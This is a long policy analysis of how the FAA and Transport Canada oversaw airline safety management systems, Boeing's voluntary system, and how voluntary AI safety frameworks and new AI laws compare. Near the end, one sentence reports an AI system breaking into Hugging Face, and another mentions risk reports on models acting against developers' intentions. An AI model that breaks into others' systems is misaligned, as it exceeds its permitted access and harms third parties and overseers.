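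Senior FAA managers told the auditors that staff at the Southwest office were not prepared to oversee the SMS when the agency accepted it, because the FAA had rushed implementation and training to meet regulatory deadlines. This is the most direct evidence on whether inspectors were ready, but it covers only one office, and managers may find it easier to blame deadlines than their own supervision. Still, the FAA had set those deadlines itself and had been running voluntary programmes since 2007.

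The auditors examined American's risk ratings in a random sample of 60 of 516 compliance actions, which are the FAA's non-punitive way of dealing with violations. The sample contained 193 findings, and American had rated 141 of them (73%) as low or very low risk, according to the full report summarized by DOT Office of Inspector General (2021).

That percentage proves little by itself, since many maintenance errors are minor. American's ratings were also low during its merger with US Airways, when it wrote more than 1,700 risk assessments. In one early batch of 72, the airline found no hazard in 46 and rated the residual risk as low in the other 26. Those ratings could easily have been right, because the changes were small and the airline was rating the risk that would remain if new controls worked.

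In one example from the audit, a mechanic signed for tyre pressure checks without ever using a gauge. American Airlines described the potential outcome as a failure to track its gauges properly, and rated the risk very low. Under the FAA's guidance, it should have rated the accident that might follow, such as a tyre failing on take-off.

American also had 14 categories of severity but used only five in its risk matrix. An official at the airline said that only these five could lead to an accident, an incident or an injury. The choice of category could change who had to accept a risk. American flew one aircraft for 877 days with an emergency slide that did not work. It filed the problem under "accident or incident", which gave a "moderate" rating, so a director could accept the risk. Under "airworthiness", a category the airline rarely used, the rating could have been "serious", and a vice-president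 or someone more senior would have had to accept the risk.

The auditors did not re-rate the 141 findings, so the number that American underrated is unknown. They criticized FAA inspectors for not checking the ratings. Inspectors said their SMS training was a general overview that did not explain how to review an airline's risk ratings.

### Weak explanations for maintenance errors

Inspectors also had trouble judging whether an airline understood why something had gone wrong. A good root cause analysis finds the underlying problem so that the airline can fix it. For example, when mechanics at American recorded excessive pressure in hot tyres, the airline found that the manual did not clearly say that hot tyres could exceed the usual maximum. The obvious fix was to clarify the manual.

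Most cases in the sample were less thorough. The 60 compliance actions covered 185 violations, and in 171 of them (92%) inspectors accepted an inadequate root cause. For 50 of these, American gave no cause or restated what had happened. When the FAA found untagged aircraft parts on a recycling bin and on top of lockers, the airline replied that the parts had been on the bin and that it could not determine why. For the other 121, American blamed human error, such as "complacency of the Supervisor", without asking why the person had made the mistake.

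The 92% figure is somewhat harsh because the FAA's guidance that human error should not count as a root cause came out in October 2020, after the period the auditors sampled, although it was already common advice in the industry. If the 121 human-error cases are not counted as inadequate, inspectors accepted a clearly inadequate answer for 50 of 185 violations, or 27%. That is still a lot for an airline whose SMS the FAA had validated years earlier.

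American Airlines said it had analysed root causes and discussed them with inspectors in person. Neither the airline nor the FAA could produce records of these discussions, and the oversight office did not start requiring written answers until mid-2018.

Inspectors had little training in root cause analysis. Of the 18 maintenance inspectors the auditors asked, five had received none, and six of the other 13 said their courses were not detailed enough for them to judge whether a fix would work. One course was a two-hour computer lesson. Inspectors accepted all 394 fixes that American proposed for the sampled violations and closed 20 of them before the airline could have carried them out.

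DOT Office of Inspector General (2019) found similar problems in the oversight of Allegiant. FAA inspectors had not consistently documented the risks of 36 in-flight engine shutdowns on the airline's MD-80 aircraft since 2011, or correctly assessed the root causes of its maintenance problems. This is weaker evidence about SMS oversight because the audit concerned maintenance and included years before airlines had to have an SMS.

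Allegiant said that safety was at the heart of its operation and that it "vehemently" disputed any suggestion otherwise, ch-aviation reported. The FAA said in a statement that its compliance actions at Allegiant had improved safety, according to WINK News' *Inspector general report says FAA missed safety risks with Allegiant Air* (2019).

### One inspector and six

In little over a year, the FAA inspected American's SMS three times and got very different results.

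| Period | Inspectors | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | One | Standard checklist of 21 questions | A finding on 1 question |
| October to December 2020 | One | Six general questions from headquarters, with no new data | No findings |
| October 2020 to March 2021 | Six | The same 21 questions, used more freely | Findings on 19 questions |

The FAA gave two reasons for the gap. Six people notice more than one, and the team's members divided up the work so that each could concentrate on particular parts of the SMS. They also used the checklist differently.

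Most of the checklist's questions were about whether American's managers had enough authority and effective processes to run an SMS. One was about how the airline measured the performance of its process for the accountable executive. The team answered with two examples of aircraft that American had flown in an unairworthy condition. The examples did not really answer the question, but they let inspectors record what they had found in the airline's operations.

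The team also reviewed violations and disclosures that the local office had already closed, to see how American had handled them. It found that American had flown an aircraft for 1,002 cycles (normally one flight each) with missing engine bushings and had not assessed the risk. One inspector could have found this by following a single case through the records, but following enough cases to see a pattern would take much longer, so the extra people probably mattered too.

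The FAA could have separated the two effects by asking one inspector to use the checklist freely, or six to use it as written. Without that comparison, the results do not show how much a larger team alone would help.

Many of the team's published findings were skipped steps, where American had failed to record a hazard, assess a risk or check a fix. Some of these failures arose later in 2020, so the January inspector could not have found them all. Even so, the large difference between the inspector's findings and the team's suggests that routine inspections were missing simple failures as well as difficult ones.

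The headquarters review was even less informative. The FAA had told inspectors at the oversight office for each major airline to answer the same six questions about how well the SMS was working. At American, the inspector reported no problems while a team was assembling 27 findings about the same system.

The team's inspection also provides some evidence that an airline could reach level four of the pilot project and still apply its processes inconsistently years later. American had a validated SMS with manuals, committees and trained staff, yet it had left some serious problems unassessed. That does not make American dangerous, and it had gone nearly two decades without a fatal accident when the audit came out.

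### Had the FAA become more lenient?

In 2015, the year Part 5 took effect, the FAA changed how it dealt with violations. Under what it now calls the Compliance Program, inspectors try to agree on a fix with the airline if the violation was neither intentional nor reckless and the airline is willing and able to correct it. They still use penalties in other cases. FAA (2016) described the aim as finding and fixing safety problems before they cause an incident.

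At American, enforcement actions fell from 572 in the five years before the change to 310 in the five years after. The FAA also took 516 compliance actions in the later period, so it responded formally to more violations than before but punished fewer.

The Allegiant case shows how the new approach could produce a weak response. In August 2015 one of the airline's pilots nearly lost control during take-off because a maintenance company had left out a pin that secured part of the flight controls. Inspectors proposed suspending the company for 30 days, but FAA regional officials reduced this to a compliance action, according to Shepardson of Reuters. Under the programme, inspectors were supposed to consider the airline's attitude and ability to comply, but not how severe a violation's outcome could be.

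The Compliance Program probably explains why some violations led to milder consequences. It doesn't explain well why inspectors failed to read risk assessments, since a cooperative inspector has at least as much reason to read them as a strict one. The program demanded more judgment from inspectors, because agreeing on a fix requires deciding whether the airline has understood the problem, whereas fining the airline requires showing that it broke a rule. The FAA introduced this approach just as inspectors were starting to deal with mandatory SMSs, which also required them to judge an airline's reasoning.

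Leniency was an older problem. In an earlier report, the inspector general found that "serious lapses" in FAA oversight let violations at Southwest go undetected for years, according to Aviation Week's *DOT IG alleges lax FAA oversight let Southwest violate ADs repeatedly*. In April 2008 a House committee held a hearing on the FAA's oversight of airlines and the abuse of "partnership programs".

Fines also continued after 2015. The FAA proposed a $715,438 penalty against Allegiant for allegedly flying an aircraft after improper engine maintenance (FAA, 2019). In January 2020 it proposed a $3.92 million penalty against Southwest for operating 44 aircraft with inaccurate weight data. Southwest eventually paid $200,000, and the FAA deferred the rest because the airline had made corrections.

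### Pressure from Southwest, and staffing

After four whistleblowers complained about the FAA's Southwest office, the FAA's own audit office investigated. The Department of Transportation (2022) sent the results to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints. The investigators found mismanagement and interference by senior FAA leaders, and evidence that Southwest and its pilots' union had pressured inspectors to give in.

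Much of this pressure arose in the committee that reviewed pilots' reports under ASAP, the employee-reporting programme. At Southwest, two or three FAA representatives typically faced nine or ten people from the airline. Company representatives wanted to close reports quickly, and union representatives wanted to accept them all. The FAA representatives often gave in, and the other members sometimes held back difficult cases until a more lenient FAA representative was available.

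In one case, the committee had not heard the cockpit voice recording when it accepted and closed a report about an aircraft that had run off the end of a runway at Burbank, California. The NTSB later listened to the recording and called the first officer's conduct "highly unprofessional".

Inspectors also doubted that headquarters would support them. Two principal inspectors said that a senior FAA official had visited Southwest's management and apologised for the local office being too "heavy-handed", without first talking to the office's staff. This account comes from interviews, and the official may have remembered the meeting differently. But the FAA's own investigators confirmed the broader complaint of mismanagement, and the agency had little reason to exaggerate it.

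The investigation makes Southwest weaker evidence of poor training, because some inspectors there had seen the problem clearly. The principal inspector doubted the airline's explanation for its weight errors, and a maintenance supervisor wrote that he could find no rule allowing him to exempt an airline from the regulations. More training would have done little for these two, who needed managers willing to support them. The auditors did not report comparable pressure at American, where inadequate training and a poor checklist are better explanations.

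Staffing probably contributed too. About 60 FAA inspectors oversaw maintenance at American, which had nearly 900 aircraft, and the local office had never before sent a team to inspect the SMS. The Tampa Bay Times reported in its investigation of Allegiant that federal auditors had been citing FAA staffing problems for about 20 years. At Southwest, the oversight office's management team changed 16 times between June 2019 and April 2022, although most of the events in the 2020 audit happened before that period. A shortage of people could explain why inspectors reviewed so few risk assessments, but not why the FAA had not told them how to review them.

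### How typical were these airlines?

A complaint and a death prompted the inspector general's audit of Southwest. Members of Congress requested the audits of Allegiant and American, at a time when Allegiant had recurring maintenance problems and American's mechanics were suing over alleged pressure to cut corners. FAA inspectors may have done better at airlines with fewer known problems, so the audits can't show how common poor oversight was across the industry.

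Some of the findings apply more widely. FAA headquarters wrote the guidance, training and checklist for inspectors at every airline, so inspectors elsewhere lacked the same help. The American Airlines sample was random, so its results describe how the FAA handled that airline's maintenance violations in general, but they are weak evidence about other airlines.

Broderick's *Inspector General Audit Finds FAA Inspection Shortcomings* reports that the audits' findings on root cause analysis were similar at all three airlines, including American, despite its long experience with SMS.

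### What changed afterwards

Southwest said it had made significant progress on the issues in the audit and "adamantly" disagreed with how the report portrayed its safety culture, according to AirlineRatings' *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk*. It called any suggestion that it would relax its standards "absolutely unfounded" in a statement to Fronteras Desk, reported in *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*. Its pilots' union was more receptive, telling members in *The DOT OIG Report on Safety* (Southwest Airlines Pilots Association, 2020) that the FAA office had not been overseeing the airline properly.

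The FAA accepted all 11 recommendations about Southwest, and the airline made progress on the specific violations. Southwest adopted new technology for counting bags, and its rate of weight-and-balance errors stayed below 0.5% from September 2020. The inspector general checked the data and closed the recommendation on that issue.

The FAA also shortened the deadline for inspecting the 88 used aircraft and said it would ground any that Southwest had not inspected by the end of January 2020. By early January the airline had finished 67 and found problems in the primary structure of 38 of them. It said it had replaced the undocumented and substandard repairs that did not meet requirements. The FAA also replaced senior leaders at its Southwest oversight office, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *FAA Rushed Oversight of Accidents Caused by Pilot Error*.

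The FAA was slower to improve how its inspectors evaluated airlines' risk assessments. Of the 11 recommendations, it set the latest deadline, September 2021, for the one on guidance for these evaluations. In the American Airlines audit, published in October 2021, the inspector general was still asking for training on the same subject. The FAA promised to start the training by the end of 2022, after assessing its inspectors' abilities.

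The FAA resisted some of the other recommendations about American. It declined to revise the SMS checklist but agreed to tell inspectors that they need not limit themselves to its questions, which would make the team's workaround official. The inspector general also wanted local offices to send teams to inspect each SMS periodically. The FAA offered to expand an existing programme in which outside inspectors evaluate an airline, but the inspector general objected that these visits happened only once every five years.

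The FAA's current handbook for inspectors rules out the practice the auditors criticised at Southwest, where the airline's acceptance of a risk substituted for compliance. An inspector can apply that rule without judging whether the airline's risk assessment is sound.

The FAA later carried out special reviews of United and Southwest, the latter after a series of close calls, and found nothing wrong at either, according to *FAA Concludes Southwest Airlines Safety Audit, Finds Nothing*, a post on the travel blog One Mile at a Time. Even if the blog is right, a clean result is hard to interpret without knowing how the inspectors looked for problems. The FAA's headquarters review of American in late 2020 also found nothing wrong.

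## What happened in Canada, which mandated first, and at Boeing, which stayed voluntary?

Canada made safety management systems (SMS) compulsory for its airlines in 2005, ten years before the United States, after pilot projects but no long voluntary phase. For years afterwards, auditors reported that inspectors lacked training and that many inspections were badly planned or never happened. This suggests that overseeing an SMS is hard whether or not a voluntary phase comes first. No regulation required Boeing to have an SMS until 2024, and the NTSB concluded that its voluntary system had been inadequate. Boeing's case shows that a company can volunteer early and still have a weak system more than a decade later.

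| | US airlines | Canadian airlines | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | Pilot project from 2007, with 77 of 83 airlines in it by 2014 | Pilot projects with airlines and small operators | Manufacturers' pilot from 2010 to 2012, then its own voluntary system |
| Rule | January 2015 | May 2005 | April 2024 |
| Complete system due | March 2018 | September 2008 | May 2027 |

### Canada's four phases

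Transport Canada, Canada's aviation regulator, announced in 1999 that it would base its oversight on safety management systems. It was the first aviation regulator in the world to require them, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Oversight of Air Transportation Safety* (2008). After running pilot projects, it concluded that companies should build their systems in stages.

The rules took effect on May 31, 2005. They applied first to 74 companies, which were airlines and the firms that maintained their aircraft. These companies were exempt until September 2008 to give them time to build a system. Companies that applied for a certificate after the rules took effect got no exemption, and the FAA later treated new US airlines the same way.

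Each company went through four phases:

1. It named an accountable executive, compared its existing practices with the requirements and wrote an implementation plan.
2. It wrote a safety management plan and set up its documentation and its reactive processes, which deal with problems that have already appeared.
3. It added a process for finding hazards before they caused trouble.
4. It completed its training, quality assurance and emergency preparations.

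The FAA later used a similar sequence for its volunteers, but the Canadian companies had legal deadlines. By September 2007, after two years and four months, inspectors had concluded that all 74 companies had the processes required for the first two phases. In the American pilot project, only 19 of 77 airlines had got past level two after seven years, although many had joined late.

The comparison is rough, because the two countries divided the work differently and the Canadian figure includes maintenance firms. Still, it suggests that airlines could build the basic parts of an SMS quickly, without first spending years in a voluntary program, as long as the law required it and the regulator set the work out in steps.

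It is much weaker evidence about quality. Transport Canada checked at each phase that the required components were in place, but waited to judge whether they worked until a company had finished all four phases.

### What the first audit found

The Auditor General's 2008 report came out in the middle of this transition. It covered how Transport Canada was managing the change but did not assess how safe Canadian flying was.

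Most of Transport Canada's roughly 890 inspectors and engineers took an introductory SMS course in 2004 and 2005, which covered subjects such as the history of SMS and how to use the assessment guide. Many took it long before they had a system to assess, which limited its value, and the department had planned no regular refresher course. The FAA's training had a similar gap ten years later.

Inspectors also got a confusing account of their future. In their SMS training they heard that the department was moving from technical specialists to systems auditors and analysts, but in 2007 it had to clarify that it would still need specialists. It had not worked out how many inspectors it needed or what skills they should have, and its workforce had shrunk by 8% in five years.

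Visiting companies to check each phase took a lot of time, so managers moved staff away from traditional audits and inspections. Transport Canada did not measure how many traditional inspections it lost as a result. This was a serious omission, because those inspections were supposed to provide oversight of the airlines until the new systems were ready.

The auditors reviewed 21 files from phase two and found that inspectors had followed their procedures with only minor deviations. In some cases, inspectors had found deficiencies and made sure companies corrected them. But most of the regional teams told the department they needed more direction. Inspectors could evidently check that a component existed, but the files do not show whether they could judge a risk assessment.

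Transport Canada accepted all the recommendations. It pointed out that no other regulator had done this before, so it had no data for predicting what training its staff would need. It also told a parliamentary committee that the transition had been successful so far, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

The FAA could not make the same excuse in 2015, because the Canadian audit was already seven years old and GAO had interviewed Transport Canada, two Canadian airlines and a Canadian airport for its 2014 report.

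### Four years later

A second audit, published in spring 2012, looked at inspections in 2010–11, when the large airlines' systems were supposed to be complete. Auditor General Michael Ferguson summarised it for the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that November.

Transport Canada now had a standard inspection method suited to SMS, and he thought the general framework was in good shape. But inspectors had completed only about two-thirds of the planned inspections, even though the plan was meant to include only higher-risk companies and operations. Most inspections did not fully follow the method. Inspectors had written an inspection plan in about 35% of the files, and those plans contained little about which tests would reveal the greatest risks.

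By the end of the audit, about 65% of inspectors had completed training on the new procedures, so many had carried out inspections in 2010–11 without completing that training.

The audit also found, in another passage quoted on openparliament.ca, that about 70% of companies had no inspection in 2010–11, although the department's own schedule called for inspecting every company yearly. The department had assessed the standard risk indicators for the five largest airlines and their maintenance organisations. It often had not used them for the other 70 or so large companies, so it had a poor basis for deciding which to inspect first.

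One of those indicators was whether a company was in financial difficulty, which might tempt it to cut corners. Transport Canada tried including this in its risk profiles but dropped it, partly because inspectors were generally not qualified to assess a company's finances, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Chapter 5, Oversight of Civil Aviation* (2013). Dropping it was probably sensible, but the episode shows how far the new work went beyond what inspectors had been hired to do.

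The department responded with 61 commitments, and the minister told it to carry out the recommendations by the end of 2013 (Transport Canada, 2012). By the November hearing, 99.2% of inspectors had taken the training on the new procedures. Officials also noted that Canadian-registered aircraft had fewer accidents in 2011 than in any year since 1976.

The department still could not say how many inspectors it needed, four years after agreeing to work it out. It had filled somewhat more than 80% of its 881 inspector positions. A senior official told the committee that he believed this was enough, and promised a plan with numbers by June 2013. The auditors blamed part of the delay on a long reorganisation and on resistance from some inspectors.

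Transport Canada's internal *Follow-up Audit of Civil Aviation* (2016) found that 17 of 19 action plans had been implemented and appeared to be working. Training was one of the two exceptions. More than ten years after the rules took effect, some mandatory specialist courses were still in development (the department removed the number from the published version), and the training action plan had covered only inspections, which were just part of an inspector's job.

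### An operator that was willing but unable

On the night of May 31, 2013, an air-ambulance helicopter crashed shortly after take-off from Moosonee, Ontario, killing both pilots and both paramedics. The operator, Ornge RW, was not required to have an SMS but had voluntarily begun to build one. The case shows what can go wrong when an inspector relies on a company to fix its own problems.

Transport Canada had been inspecting Ornge often and in detail. When inspectors found a problem, they asked for a corrective action plan, in which the company sets out how it will return to compliance. They believed that stronger measures were either unavailable or inappropriate for a company willing to cooperate. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, found in *TSB Recommendation A16-13* (2016) that inspectors therefore gave more weight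 to Ornge's willingness than to its ability to do the work. It also found that inspectors' training and guidance had left them uncertain about what to do.

The FAA's oversight of Southwest went wrong in a similar way when inspectors repeatedly gave the cooperative airline more time. Ornge is weaker evidence about the SMS mandate because the mandate did not cover it. But two other TSB investigations found similar problems with oversight. In one, inspectors frequently visited a high-risk operator but kept looking at its management processes and missed unsafe flying practices. In the other, an operator still moving to an SMS struggled to produce acceptable corrective plans, and Transport Canada postponed further inspections while it waited for them.

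It is reasonable for an inspector to wait if the company can do the work, but an inspector who cannot tell which companies are capable will sometimes leave the worst operators alone the longest.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended that Transport Canada regularly assess every operator's safety management system. In *TSB Recommendation A16-14* (2016), it also asked the department to match its inspections and enforcement to each operator's ability to manage risk.

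### Why Canada stopped assessing whole systems

By 2019 Transport Canada's inspectors no longer examined a company's whole management system by default. Instead they did process inspections, which look at one area of the operation, such as training or maintenance records. These check whether the process complies with the rules and gives consistent results. Inspectors did a full SMS assessment only when something had raised concern and a special advisory board called for one.

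The department argued that it could now visit more kinds of operators more often and concentrate on the highest-risk areas. It also gave inspectors new worksheets for checking particular SMS processes, and by spring 2020 most inspectors had taken a two-day course built around realistic scenarios. This was probably better preparation than the course in 2004 and 2005.

The TSB replied that an airline can comply with the rules in every area an inspector samples and still manage risk poorly. Both arguments have some force. If a regulator lacks the staff for broad inspections, narrow ones are better than none. But airlines manage risk across departments, so an inspector who looks at one process at a time may never see that the company keeps making the same misjudgement.

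In September 2021, Transport Canada acknowledged that SMS oversight was a weakness in its programme. It planned new tools and training, but paused the work to take account of a 2023 ICAO audit. The TSB rated the department's response on regular assessments unsatisfactory in 2024 and 2025, and raised the rating to "satisfactory in part" in March 2026.

Witnesses before the Commons transport committee had been sharply divided over the same issue in 2017, as *New Push for SMS* (Werfelman, 2017) reported. The head of the TSB wanted every commercial operator to have an SMS. Virgil Moshansky, the judge who led the inquiry into a fatal 1989 crash at Dryden, Ontario, had recommended these systems, but he told the committee that they were never meant to replace direct oversight. The committee recommended extending the requirement and asked for more on-site inspections by properly trained staff.

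That extension has not happened. In 2008 Transport Canada aimed to include small operators from March 2009, and it later said that all the organisations it regulated would have an SMS by 2015, as the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Watchlist 2012* (2012) noted. It then put the plan on hold. More than 90% of Canadian commercial operators are still not required to have an SMS, according to the Board's *Safety Management* (2025). Many are building scaled-down systems anyway, but Transport Canada does not monitor whether those systems work.

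### Did the mandate make Canadian airlines safer?

The TSB compares operators that must have an SMS with those that need not. The figures run from 2010 to June 2025.

| Operators | SMS required | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes | 90 | 13 |
| Commuter, air taxi and aerial work | No | 766 | 221 |
| Flight training | No | 319 | 21 |

These totals are poor evidence that the mandate worked. The groups differ in size, aircraft and type of flying, and the TSB gives no rate per flight or per hour. Air taxis often fly small aircraft to remote places with short gravel runways and little weather information. They would probably have more accidents than large airlines even if both had excellent safety management.

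The TSB's findings about safety management are more informative. It made such findings in 27 investigations over the same period, ten of them at operators required to have an SMS and 17 at operators with no such duty. Those ten account for 13 deaths, the same number as all the airline deaths in the table. So it seems that every fatal accident at a Canadian airline in those 15 years involved some question about how the company managed safety, although it was required to have a system for doing so.

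Thirteen deaths in 15 years is also a very good record. It fits equally well with systems that prevented many accidents but missed a few and with systems that made little difference to airlines that were already safe.

Canada's railways provide a longer test, because they have been required to have safety management systems since 2001. The Transportation Safety Board says the railways have yet to show that these systems reduce risk. Transport Canada's audits still find weaknesses in how the railways assess risk, and US auditors found problems in the same area. The cause is therefore probably not specific to one regulator or to how one country introduced its rule.

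### Boeing's voluntary system

Two years after the manufacturers' pilot ended, Boeing told GAO that it was building an SMS to ICAO's standard and expected to finish by mid-2015. Honeywell, another participant, gave the same date.

At that point a rule for manufacturers seemed fairly close. The FAA's January 2014 plan called for a proposal by January 2016 and a final rule by June 2017. But in April 2014 an FAA official told GAO that the agency had not decided when to propose a requirement, and the final rule came almost seven years later than planned. Boeing therefore could not be as sure of a rule as the airlines, which knew from 2010 that Congress had ordered one for them.

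Boeing's SMS stopped being purely voluntary in December 2015, when the company agreed to pay $12 million to settle a group of FAA enforcement cases and committed, among other things, to keep building the system. This gave the FAA some hold over Boeing, but much less than a regulation would have. The agency could collect further penalties if Boeing broke the agreement, and in 2021 Boeing paid $5.4 million for missing some of its obligations, though the SMS itself may not have been late.

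Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An international review of the aircraft's flight control system followed, and in December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to require companies that both design and build aircraft to have an SMS. Around the same time, the FAA accepted Boeing's voluntary SMS, about ten years after Boeing joined the pilot and more than five years after the date it had given GAO.

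### What the panel and the NTSB found

The same 2020 law set up a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture and safety management. In February 2024, the panel reported 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found that Boeing's SMS documents followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but many employees did not know what the system was for or how it worked. The procedures and training were complicated and kept changing. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

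This is roughly what one would expect from a system that passed a review of its manuals. Much of an SMS depends on employees reporting what they see, and if they are afraid to report or don't know how, the people assessing risk don't learn about those hazards.

Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up, but had more work to do. The FAA gave the company 90 days to produce a plan and told it to combine its SMS with its quality system, which is meant to make sure each aircraft matches its design.

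By then a third accident had drawn attention to the factory. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. No one died. Boeing workers had opened the plug during production so that others could repair damaged rivets, and had closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place. They had also not recorded the removal, and a record would have prompted an inspection.

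In June 2025 the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its process for removing parts. It cited the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing cause, because the agency had not ensured that Boeing addressed repeated and systemic problems with that process. The NTSB also concluded that in the two years before the accident, Boeing's voluntary SMS was inadequate, lacked formal FAA oversight and did not proactively identify and reduce risks.

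Boeing said it regretted the accident and was continuing to strengthen safety and quality. The FAA said it had fundamentally changed how it oversaw the company. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, had already told a Senate committee in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off, with too many paperwork audits and too few inspections. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada had made much the same complaint about Transport Canada. Its *Safety management and oversight* describes an imbalance between auditing companies' processes and traditional inspections.

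Requiring an SMS might have helped. Safety assurance is supposed to catch patterns like repeated failures to record removed parts, and if the SMS had been mandatory, the FAA could have made a formal finding if Boeing missed the pattern. But Boeing already had to follow its approved production processes, and the FAA already had the power to enforce them. The FAA did not act on those violations, and its record at Southwest suggests it might not have acted on a weak SMS either.

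### What the US airlines owed to their voluntary phase

Canada and Boeing are the most useful comparisons for the US airlines, but neither is a controlled one. Canada also ran pilot projects before its mandate, so it differs from the United States in how long the voluntary period lasted and how many volunteers took part. Its inspectorate was also being reorganised and was short of staff, which could explain missed inspections under any kind of rule.

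The auditors in the two countries also measured different things. In Canada they counted inspections, plans and training courses. In the United States they read individual cases and asked whether inspectors should have accepted the airline's explanation. Their reports therefore can't be used to compare how well American and Canadian inspectors judged risk assessments.

Unlike the airlines, Boeing designs and builds aircraft. A separate branch of the FAA oversees manufacturers, with about 950 engineers and inspectors in 2014, so Boeing's case isn't direct evidence about the inspectors who oversee airlines. Investigators also examined Boeing because its aircraft had accidents. Nobody has examined the other volunteers from the manufacturers' pilot as closely, and some of them may have built good systems.

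With those limits in mind, the mandate probably mattered more than the voluntary phase in getting every US airline to build a system. Canadian companies moved quickly under a regulatory deadline, while Boeing, which had none, ran years past its own target. The voluntary phase probably made the US transition easier and cheaper to plan, but Canada managed a similar transition without a long voluntary phase.

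Canada assigned its inspectors to mandatory systems almost at once, while the FAA gave some of its inspectors years to observe voluntary ones. Investigators later found both regulators relying on companies' own plans and explanations, which suggests that neither approach solved this problem for inspectors. The FAA might still have done even worse without the voluntary phase.

### The 2024 extension of Part 5

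In April 2024 the FAA extended Part 5 from airlines to charter and commuter operators, air-tour operators, manufacturers that hold the approvals both to design and to build a product, and companies that license their designs to others. Congress had ordered only part of this extension. The FAA added the charter and air-tour operators on its own authority.

The FAA based its case for the rule on accidents. From 2015 to 2019, charter and commuter operators had 215 accidents that killed 121 people, and air-tour operators had 33 that killed 16. The FAA identified 39 of these accidents, all fatal or causing serious injuries, that an SMS could have mitigated. It estimated that the rule would cost $47.4 million a year, excluding the cost of fixing the hazards that companies find. Unlike in 2015, it did not quantify the benefits.

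The FAA gave existing charter and air-tour operators three years to comply, after first proposing two, and exempted some single-pilot operators from parts of the rule. Manufacturers had six months to submit an implementation plan and three years to put their safety management systems in place. Congress also required manufacturers' systems to include confidential employee reporting and a code of ethics, which is directly relevant to the expert panel's findings at Boeing.

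As in 2015, companies that had adopted an SMS voluntarily got no exemption. But Congress told the FAA to make sure the new systems would be consistent with those manufacturers already had, so a company such as Boeing should be able to adapt its existing SMS.

In 2015 the FAA required an airline's finished SMS to be acceptable to the agency. A charter or air-tour operator now declares to the FAA that it complies, and the FAA does not have to accept the system first. Airlines had to revise their systems to meet the new requirements, but they did not need the FAA to accept the revisions. This spares inspectors a rush of reviews at the deadline, but an inspector may not look closely at a small operator's SMS until some time after the operator has declared it complete.

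The rule took effect on May 28, 2024. Manufacturers' plans were due late that November, and the complete systems are due by late May 2027. As of December 2026, existing manufacturers, charter operators and air-tour companies still have almost six months left, so it is too early to count how many will comply. Even in 2027, the declarations will show only how many operators say they have an SMS.

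## Which voluntary AI safety arrangements resemble the pilot project?

As of December 2026, the closest match to the pilot project is the access that Anthropic and OpenAI give to outside evaluators, who examine the companies' own evidence about risk and publish their conclusions. But these evaluators are private organisations, so government inspectors gain no experience from this work. The White House Accord of September 2026 resembles the pilot project in its paperwork, with a plan due first and working controls later, but the companies have yet to agree on detailed standards. No arrangement has all the main parts of the pilot project, and some of AI developers' safety work is no longer voluntary.

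### Safety frameworks and risk reports

Fifteen US companies gave the Biden administration voluntary safety commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). In May 2024, an overlapping group of 16 companies from several continents pledged to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. By February 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had published safety frameworks, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

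Each company writes its own framework. A framework is closest to an airline's safety policy and blank risk matrix, because it sets out how the company will judge risks before it has a particular one to assess. Some companies also publish risk reports, which apply the framework to real models. Anthropic's August 2026 report, for example, has one section on AI that automates AI research and another on models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings.

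METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to material the public hasn't seen. For a 2025 pilot report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For the February 2026 report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May 2026, METR published its original review and an updated one that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR's role resembles that of the FAA mentor at Miami Air, who challenged the airline's answers before the FAA validated its plan.

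### What is already law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Each company must also regularly send the state summaries of how it has assessed catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

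SB 53 lets a company decide much of what goes in its framework, but the company must follow what it writes. An airline's operations manual is similar, since its procedures bind only that airline. However, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Plaintiffs have already cited the act in a class action against OpenAI over its AI's break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

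New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar publication duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies that provide the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that follows the code's safety chapter sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and in many cases must bring in independent evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code in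 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the act applies to both.

### Testing by government institutes

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published results on the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software, and on how well its safeguards held up.

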